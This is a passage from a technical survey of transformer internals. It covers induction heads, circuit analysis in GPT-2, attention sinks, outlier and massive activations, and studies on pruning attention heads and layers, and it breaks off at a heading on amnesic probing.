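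Induction heads need more than one layer, because an attention score depends only on the vectors of the two tokens involved, and the vector for "sat" contains nothing about "cat" until a head in an earlier layer has run. To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues used repeated sequences of random tokens, so that a model couldn't predict the next token by remembering which words usually go together. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and also made that token more likely to be predicted.

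Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in two-layer models by replacing the heads' attention weights with exact rules. A rule of always attending to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that used exact matches recovered only about 65%, and matching two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple description therefore leaves out part of what an induction head does.

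Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, but only correlational for large models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Clark and colleagues had already described previous-token heads in BERT, and Elena Voita and colleagues had found similar ones in translation models. Olsson and colleagues cite both and offer a reason why this apparently trivial pattern is useful. A previous-token head supplies the information another head uses to determine where to attend. But they studied causal models, so their work doesn't establish what BERT's four previous-token heads do.

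### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, like BERT-base. The task was to supply the missing name at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar sentences. GPT-2 preferred "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of cases. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from sentences containing other names, and worked backwards from the heads that directly affected the answer. The main steps are:

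| Heads | Position | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Second "John" | First "John" or the token after it | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Subject-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With all other heads neutralised, it kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but it is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from the model, the preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They also found that removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

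The indirect object identification circuit finds the name that has not been repeated, whatever its grammatical role. When "Mary had a good day" was inserted before the last sentence, both names were repeated, and GPT-2 chose the wrong one 23% of the time. When another mention of John was inserted instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Someone who saw only the name movers' attention from "to" to "Mary" could easily mistake them for syntactic heads.

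BERT papers had described similar attention patterns. Clark and colleagues' coreference head links repeated mentions, much as duplicate-token heads do. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) presents BERT's syntactic heads and the GPT-2 circuit together as evidence of nearly discrete processing. The circuit analysis also shows what each head writes and which heads use that output, which can reverse the interpretation of an attention map. For example, GPT-2's negative name movers attend to names just as its name movers do, but they make the attended name less likely.

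### Syntactic heads in recent studies

Heads that attend from verbs to subjects also exist in GPT-2, where *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) found some whose attention changes when the subject and verb differ in number. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether such heads determine which noun GPT-2 small treats as the subject. In "The woman by the window is", "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. They forced four known subject-verb heads to attend only to "window" from the verb, and measured

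$$\sigma=\frac{P-P_{\text{window}}}{P_{\text{woman}}-P_{\text{window}}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of "amused" when the choice is between these two words. $P_{\text{woman}}$ and $P_{\text{window}}$ are the same probability after "The woman is" and "The window is". A score of 1 means that the model treats the woman as the subject, and 0 that it treats the window as the subject.

The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. If these heads alone determined the subject, it should have fallen below 0.5. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect than redirecting the syntactic ones in 12% of resamples, so the difference was not significant by this measure. It was significant by a measure based on all possible next words, where the random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5% of resamples. With 48 sentences and one small model, the study can't rule out a moderate role for the syntactic heads,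 but it does show that information about the subject also reaches the prediction by other routes.

A single head can matter more for a narrower task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies one head in layer 13 of Pythia 1B that carries the subject's number, singular or plural, to the position where the model predicts the verb. Individual feed-forward neurons perform most of the rest of the computation. This is compatible with Timkey and Linzen's result, because choosing between "is" and "are" requires much less information about the subject than choosing between "amused" and "dusty".

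The role of attention heads also varies between models and grammatical constructions. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) copied the activations of single heads between translation prompts. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the most influential head affected the syntax of the output up to three to five times as much as the average head, but in mGPT, another multilingual model, it had less than twice the average effect. Across seven models, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found that agreement mainly involves units in the feed-forward layers, while constructions such as questions with a displaced word mainly involve attention units. Studying only attention heads would therefore miss much of how these models handle agreement.

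## Separator tokens, attention sinks and outlier dimensions

Clark and colleagues ignored the special tokens when they tested BERT's heads for grammar, but those tokens receive much of the attention. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, more than half of the attention weight goes to the separator token, SEP. Most of the inputs had 128 tokens, including two SEPs, so an even spread would have given SEP about 1/64 of the weight. Early layers attend more to CLS, and the deepest layers attend more to periods and commas.

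### Attending to SEP as a way to do nothing

Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to SEP when its function does not apply to the current word. For example, the head that links direct objects to their verbs mostly attends to SEP from words that aren't nouns. They doubted that SEP collects information about the whole segment for other heads to read, because heads would then attend broadly from SEP, and more than 90% of the attention from SEP goes to SEP tokens.

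To check this, they computed how much BERT's training loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5, where attention to SEP becomes high, this gradient is very small for SEP. The result overlaps with the finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that SEP's transformed vectors are very short. Since a head's output $y_i$ is the weighted sum of these vectors $f(x_j)$, the chain rule gives

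$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\cdot f(x_j)$$

and a short vector $f(x_j)$ makes the gradient small. The two findings are partly the same fact measured in two ways.

A gradient also measures only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't show what happens when SEP is missing and its attention weight has to go to other tokens. Experiments on causal models came closer to testing that.

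### Attention sinks in causal models

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the first token of a text in all but its two lowest layers, whatever that token is. They called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. The first token tends to receive the excess weight because every later token can attend to it.

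Xiao and colleagues were trying to run models on very long texts with limited memory. A causal model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and the simplest way to save memory is to discard the oldest. The table shows what this did to Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
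|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First four and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks in the first positions work almost as well as the original words, so the model needs tokens there, but their content matters little. The collapse follows from the softmax. If the sink takes 90% of a head's weight, discarding it multiplies every other weight by ten, which amplifies information that the head had nearly suppressed.

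The damage varied between models. With only recent tokens in memory, Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 17.90 and MPT-7B one of 460.29. Restoring the first token lowered these to 12.12 and 14.99. Llama-2-7B needed about four initial tokens for a full recovery. Xiao and colleagues suspected that it had learned to use several sinks because its training samples did not all begin with the same token. A small model they trained with a learned placeholder at the start of every sample needed only that placeholder as a sink.

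### When sinks form and how to remove them

If the softmax is responsible, models without it should have no sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proved that softmax attention needs a sink for tasks in which a head should act only at a trigger token, a situation close to the one Clark and colleagues described for BERT. A one-layer model with ReLU attention solved one such task with almost no weight on the first token.

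*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they let heads do nothing, which keeps the model from mixing the information of different tokens too much. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation, that sinks let a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard model, 46.0% of heads had a strong sink on the first token. When the training loss covered only positions from 1,024 to 4,096, that share fell to 13.0%, with no change in perplexity. Reducing each head to 8 dimensions, from the standard model's 128, lowered the share to 4.1%, presumably because a small head has too little room to keep the sink's key apart from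 the others, but that model predicted text worse.

The most effective remedy was a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current hidden state. The gate can switch the head off directly, and with it only 6.4% of heads had a strong sink. Gates with fixed values left the figure at 41.3%, so the gate's value needs to be computed separately for each token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) had already removed sinks this way from models with 1 and 15 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

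Another remedy gives each head an artificial sink. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes the version in recent open models, which adds a learned number $s$ for each head to the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(s)+\sum_{\ell\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_\ell/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are the query and key vectors, and $d$ is their dimension. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one, and the missing share contributes nothing to the output.

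Some sinks do pass on information, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while others had vectors of normal length and sent the same information to many tokens. Gating removed the first kind but increased the second. Kobayashi and colleagues measured short vectors for BERT's SEP, which puts it with the sinks that do nothing. An attention map alone could not have shown which kind it was.

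### Anisotropy and cosine similarity

A few coordinates of the hidden states take much larger values than the rest. This effect first appeared in measurements of similarity. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) computed the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone.

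A single coordinate can produce such a cone. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding a third coordinate of 10 to both gives

$$\cos=\frac{1\cdot1+1\cdot(-1)+10\cdot10}{\sqrt{102}\,\sqrt{102}}=\frac{100}{102}\approx0.98$$

Even the opposite vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would reach 0.96. The measure now says almost nothing about the first two coordinates.

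Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that this happens in real models. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate each one's share, $u_iv_i/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, for vectors $u$ and $v$. They also removed the largest contributor and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates explained:

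| | Average cosine | Share from one coordinate (%) | Variation explained without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3 | 56.6 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6 | 12.4 |
| GloVe (static vectors) | 0.10 | 10.5 | 98.7 |

In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate out of 768 largely determines which words look similar. In GPT-2, three coordinates have this effect. Ethayarajh had corrected for anisotropy by subtracting the average similarity of random words, but this can't correct for a dominant coordinate whose value also varies from word to word.

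To remedy this, Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities then matched human judgements of word meaning better in almost every layer, and the upper layers did about as well as the middle ones. Earlier studies had concluded from raw similarities that the upper layers lose word meaning, but that apparent loss now looks like an artefact of the measure.

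### Disabling outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, asked whether BERT needs its extreme coordinates. They looked for them in the last step of each layer, where layer normalisation multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In BERT-base, both numbers were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers for only two coordinates, 308 and 381. Setting their scales and biases to zero throughout the model changes 48 of its 110 million weights. The table gives the loss on masked words, where lower is better:

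| | Full model | Outliers disabled | As many random coordinates disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

Disabling both outliers in BERT-base after fine-tuning lowered its score by 44.1 points on a test of sentence similarity and by 32.3 on one of grammatical acceptability. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered the score by at most 2.9 points on any task, so the model can learn to do without them.

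Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate similarity do not dominate predictions. Removing them from the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet changed the predictions very little. They tested only the last four layers, removing a coordinate from one layer at a time. Kovaleva and colleagues also found little effect when they disabled the outliers in BERT's last layer alone, but the loss grew as they included more layers. The two papers' results seem contradictory, but they are compatible if the earlier layers depend on these coordinates and the output does not.

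### Outliers and low-precision inference

Outliers became a practical problem when engineers tried to run large models with 8-bit integers, which need half the memory of 16-bit numbers. The standard method scales all values so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds them. If the largest value is 2, a value of 0.2 becomes 13, but with an outlier of 60 it becomes 0.42, which rounds to zero.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that such outliers affect every layer and about 75% of token positions in causal models with at least 6.7 billion parameters. At that size, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six coordinates. Setting those six coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for random coordinates. The spread of outliers looks sudden when plotted against model size but gradual when plotted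 against perplexity, so it may depend more on how well a model predicts text than on its size.

LLM.int8() keeps the outlier coordinates in 16-bit precision and converts the remaining 99.9% of values to 8 bits. In a model with 13 billion parameters, rounding all values to 8 bits raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, and the mixed method brought it back to 12.45.

Like the outlier coordinates in BERT, these have extreme values almost everywhere in the text. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at BERT's outlier coordinates for up to 95% of tokens.

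### Massive activations

A different kind of extreme value occurs at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four such values among the about 40,000 in a Llama-2-7B hidden state for a short text. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. These extreme values always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

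Setting these four values to zero in layer 2, where they first appear, cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, close to guessing on several of them. Setting them to their average over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs the values as constants, and they carry almost no information about the particular text. Kovaleva and colleagues tested only removal, so some of the damage in BERT could also come from losing a constant.

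Massive activations differ from the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues described. Llama-2-7B has 10 outlier coordinates by their definition, and neither of the two coordinates with massive activations is among them. But massive activations cause numerical trouble too. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), those in Gemma 3 exceeded the range of a common 16-bit format and became infinite.

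### Do sinks and outliers have one cause?

Sinks and massive activations occur at the same tokens, and in Llama-2-7B they appear at almost the same depth. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how massive activations produce sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every text. This brings its vector close to a direction that one or two early feed-forward layers amplify to huge values. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger for this amplification to a single input coordinate of such a layer. Residual connections carry the huge values to later layers. Before each attention step, normalisation rescales the vector, leaving little except the extreme coordinates. The first token's key is then nearly identical in every text, and heads can learn queries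 that match it.

This is one route to a sink, but the retrained models show that neither effect requires the other:

| | Heads with a strong sink (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each step | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |
| Gate on each head | 6.4 | 186 | 10.1 |
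| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The second and third models have sinks without very large activations, and the last has the largest activations but few sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* also found sinks without massive activations when it gated the value vectors instead of the heads' outputs. Gating each head's output removes both sinks and massive activations, which suggests that models often use massive activations to build sinks, though they can build them in other ways.

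Outliers can't arise in quite the same way in BERT, because it normalises after each step, which stops huge values from accumulating through the residual connections. In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a more direct link between outliers and heads that do nothing. Such a head puts nearly all its weight on SEP. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so pushing the other weights towards zero takes ever larger differences between scores, and training produces outliers to create them. Gating the heads or clipping the softmax reduced the outliers in BERT, which is good evidence that heads doing nothing cause many of them.

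Attention heads' inability to switch off is unlikely to be the only cause of outlier dimensions. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links BERT's outlier dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training text, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that such dimensions help language models by raising the probability of frequent tokens. That would be useful even in a model whose heads could switch off.

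## Removing attention heads

If many heads spend most of their attention on separators and other sinks, a model might work just as well without those heads. Researchers tested this by deleting heads, which is called pruning, and measuring how much worse the model performed. Later work followed two papers from May 2019, one that retrained the model while removing heads and one that did not.

### Gates that close during training

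*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) mainly studied a transformer that translates English into Russian, not BERT. Its encoder has the same kind of layers as BERT, but only six, with eight heads each. The model learned from translated sentences instead of masked words.

They first looked for heads with recognisable roles. A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head finds one of four grammatical relations clearly more often than a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance. On film subtitles, the best head linked objects to their verbs in 84% of cases, compared with 46% for the baseline. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest word in the sentence.

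To remove heads, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 deletes it. A penalty on the number of open gates would push training to close them, but a count has no useful gradient. They therefore drew each gate at random during training, from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones, and penalised the probability that the gate is open:

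$$L(\theta,\phi)=L_{\text{xent}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{h}\bigl(1-P(g_i=0\mid\phi_i)\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\phi_i$ the parameters of gate $i$'s distribution and $h$ the number of heads. The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty for each open gate, so training closes a gate if doing so adds less than $\lambda$ to the translation loss. Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model, froze the decoder, and trained the encoder and the gates together. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed.

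On WMT, a standard translation dataset, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model's BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. On subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. Heads with positional or syntactic roles were the last to be removed. With 17 heads left in the subtitle model, every role was still present.

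The other 38 heads in the WMT model may still have had a function before they were pruned. The encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, and some roles moved to the remaining heads, with positional heads starting to track grammatical relations as well. When Voita and colleagues pruned the decoder too, leaving 26 of 144 heads, the model scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 28.41 for a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads. The extra heads may have helped the model learn, even if they weren't needed once it was trained.

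### Ranking heads by a gradient

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining from a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from a larger translation model. When they removed one head at a time from the translation model's encoder, only 8 of its 96 heads made a significant difference, and removing four of those improved the translations.

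To remove many heads, they needed an order. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, normally 1, and measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that mask:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output for input $x$. The product estimates how much the loss would change if that output shrank to zero. Without the absolute value, a head whose removal would raise the loss by 0.2 on one sentence and lower it by 0.2 on another would score 0 and look useless. With it, the head scores 0.2.

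Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked heads first. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Even removing half of BERT's heads, which hurt its performance, made it at most 17.5% faster.

Removing several attention heads together can damage a model even if removing any one of them would not. This happens when two heads supply the same information, because either one can still supply it if the other is removed. BERT still worked when any one layer was reduced to a single head, but not when all layers were. In a simplified mathematical model of attention, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that the number of removable heads is close to the total number of heads minus the number of features to track, so about 12 of 16 heads could be removed if there were 4 features.

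### Retraining the parts that pruning rejects

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. It holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could match it if trained alone. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) found such subnetworks in BERT by deleting individual weights instead of heads. The share of weights it could delete ranged from 40% for a question-answering dataset to 90% for a dataset of duplicate questions. For MNLI it was 70%, and the subnetwork scored 82.6%, compared with 82.4% for the full model.

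Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested whether the parts of BERT removed by pruning could learn too. On nine GLUE tasks, they removed the heads and feed-forward layers with the lowest importance scores from BERT-base, as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. They called what remained the "good" subnetwork, and also built a random subnetwork of the same size and a "bad" one made up, as far as possible, of the removed parts. They then restored the pretrained weights and fine-tuned each subnetwork separately.

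On most tasks the random subnetworks did about as well as the good ones. The table compares the bad ones with simpler systems, by average score across the tasks:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common class | 0.42 |
| Random subnetwork of BERT with untrained weights | 0.52 |
| LSTM on static word vectors | 0.66 |
| "Bad" subnetwork of pretrained BERT | 0.67 |
| LSTM on ELMo vectors | 0.68 |

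The 15-point gap between the two BERT subnetworks shows that even a poor selection of parts retains much of what BERT learned in pretraining. However, most good subnetworks contained over half the model, so a bad one of the same size had to include some of the same parts. The result also depends on removing whole components. When Prasanna and colleagues deleted individual weights instead, the bad subnetworks averaged only 0.51.

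Prasanna and colleagues found that which heads survived depended heavily on the random seed used in fine-tuning. Agreement between five seeds was 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The heads that survived with every seed were no more likely than others to have attention patterns that could be linguistic (the correlation was 0.015). This conflicts with what Voita and colleagues found in translation, but Prasanna and colleagues judged heads only by the general shape of their attention maps, and translation may require more grammar than GLUE does. Prasanna and colleagues thought the GLUE tasks were probably easy to learn.

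### Self-repair

Retraining lets the remaining parts of a model compensate for what was removed, but some compensation happens immediately, with all weights fixed. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 are one example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter causal language model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual-recall prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's original top answer.

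After an ablation, a later attention layer often raised that score more than it had before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push the top answer down, did so less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the source of backup heads. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be the most robust to removal, so a small effect can mean either that a component is unimportant or that it is well backed up.

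Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

When researchers remove an attention head, the rest of the model can compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured this with the correct next token's logit, which is its score before the softmax. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The paper found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

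Possibly 30% of the recovery after a head is removed comes from layer normalisation rather than from other components taking over. Removing a head tends to shorten the final hidden state, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Amplifying a logit of 10 by 2% restores 0.2.

Layers also counteract one another in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the hidden state. In five of seven model families, the later layer partly reversed the earlier layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. The reversal changed when the researchers altered the earlier layer's contribution. GPT-2 has backup heads but not this pattern, so the pattern can't be the only source of self-repair.

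The remaining heads cannot fully compensate for heavy pruning. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) studied a known circuit for comparing years. Accuracy was 53.5% after removing the half of the heads with the smallest weights, and 1.0% after removing a random half. As the circuit's output heads failed, an earlier head's causal effect grew.

### Pruning heads in larger models

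Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, applied Michel and colleagues' score to OPT-66B, a causal model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They tested 14 tasks without retraining the model, ranking the heads separately for each task. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were removed. Only about 20% of the feed-forward layers could be removed with little loss of accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 10% when it did. The most important heads overlapped with the induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

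Most of these tasks are multiple-choice, which makes them a lenient test. Bansal and colleagues tried one average ranking of heads on two new tasks. It worked almost as well as the task's own ranking on multiple-choice mathematics, but less well on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

More recent work also finds that the effect of pruning depends on the measure. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) chose what to prune by how much attention goes to the first token, the usual sink. Pruning 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B this way lowered average multiple-choice accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.641, but perplexity worsened more. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed heads that were redundant on a chosen benchmark. Performance on that benchmark held up and sometimes improved, but the models reproduced far fewer passages of their training text word for word.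 That loss may be welcome, but it means the "redundant" heads had been doing something the benchmark did not measure.

### Retrieval heads

A clearer case of heads that some tests miss comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. A head copies a token if the model generates that token while the head's largest attention weight is on it in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is

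$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9.

In four model families, only 3 to 6% of heads had a retrieval score above 0.1. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's test result below 50, while disabling random heads did much less harm. A model missing some retrieval heads might give only part of the answer, such as the sandwich but not the park, and a model missing all of them gave a different, made-up activity. Models fine-tuned from the same base had largely the same retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the retrieval score to find these heads.

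In Mistral-7B, disabling retrieval heads lowered F1 on questions about news articles by up to 23.1%. On exam questions and school mathematics, disabling them made little difference when the model answered directly, but greatly reduced performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because it then has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. A pruning study that tested only direct answers could therefore conclude that these heads are dispensable.

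### Removing whole layers

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that existing scores do not reliably identify the most redundant heads, and removes attention from the high layers altogether. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, had gone further and removed entire layers, feed-forward part included. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the hidden state $x$ of a text's last token $T$ before and after it:

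$$d\left(x^{(\ell)},x^{(\ell+n)}\right)=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)}\cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x_T^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x_T^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

They deleted the block with the smallest distance, usually a deep one, and then repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, stayed nearly flat until they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B and about 20% in Qwen models. It then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing.

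But in Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. They also considered whether the length of the answers caused the drop, and found that MMLU scores held up under pruning even when the model wrote out its reasoning. That is weak evidence against length as the cause, because writing out the reasoning had lowered the intact model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%, so its answers may not have depended on the written steps. The drop on HellaSwag is better evidence, since that test requires no long answer.

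*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Nearly all layers matter for predicting the current token, but computations in the second half of the network depend very little on one another. Deleting a deep layer therefore removes that layer's contribution without disrupting later layers much. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed this underuse of depth in Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes.

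In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and asked it questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing certain middle layers lowered accuracy substantially, so pruning had damaged the model's arithmetic and not just its ability to write a long solution. Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B led to many unbalanced parentheses in code. Summaries of news articles mostly remained good.

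Retraining did not fully repair the damage. After losing a quarter of its layers, Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write the answer. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems, using solutions from the intact models. The table gives accuracy on the test problems in per cent:

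| | Intact | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 11.3 |

More retraining may not be enough either. Minitron, a public model made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and retraining on about 94 billion tokens, scored only 23.9% on GSM8K after further fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, not as proof that full recovery is impossible, because Minitron's developers chose the layers and training data differently.

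## Interventions on internal representations

Deleting a head or a layer removes everything it contributes, so researchers can't tell from the damage which information the model lost. To test for one property, such as a word's part of speech, they need a narrower edit that leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

### Amnesic probing

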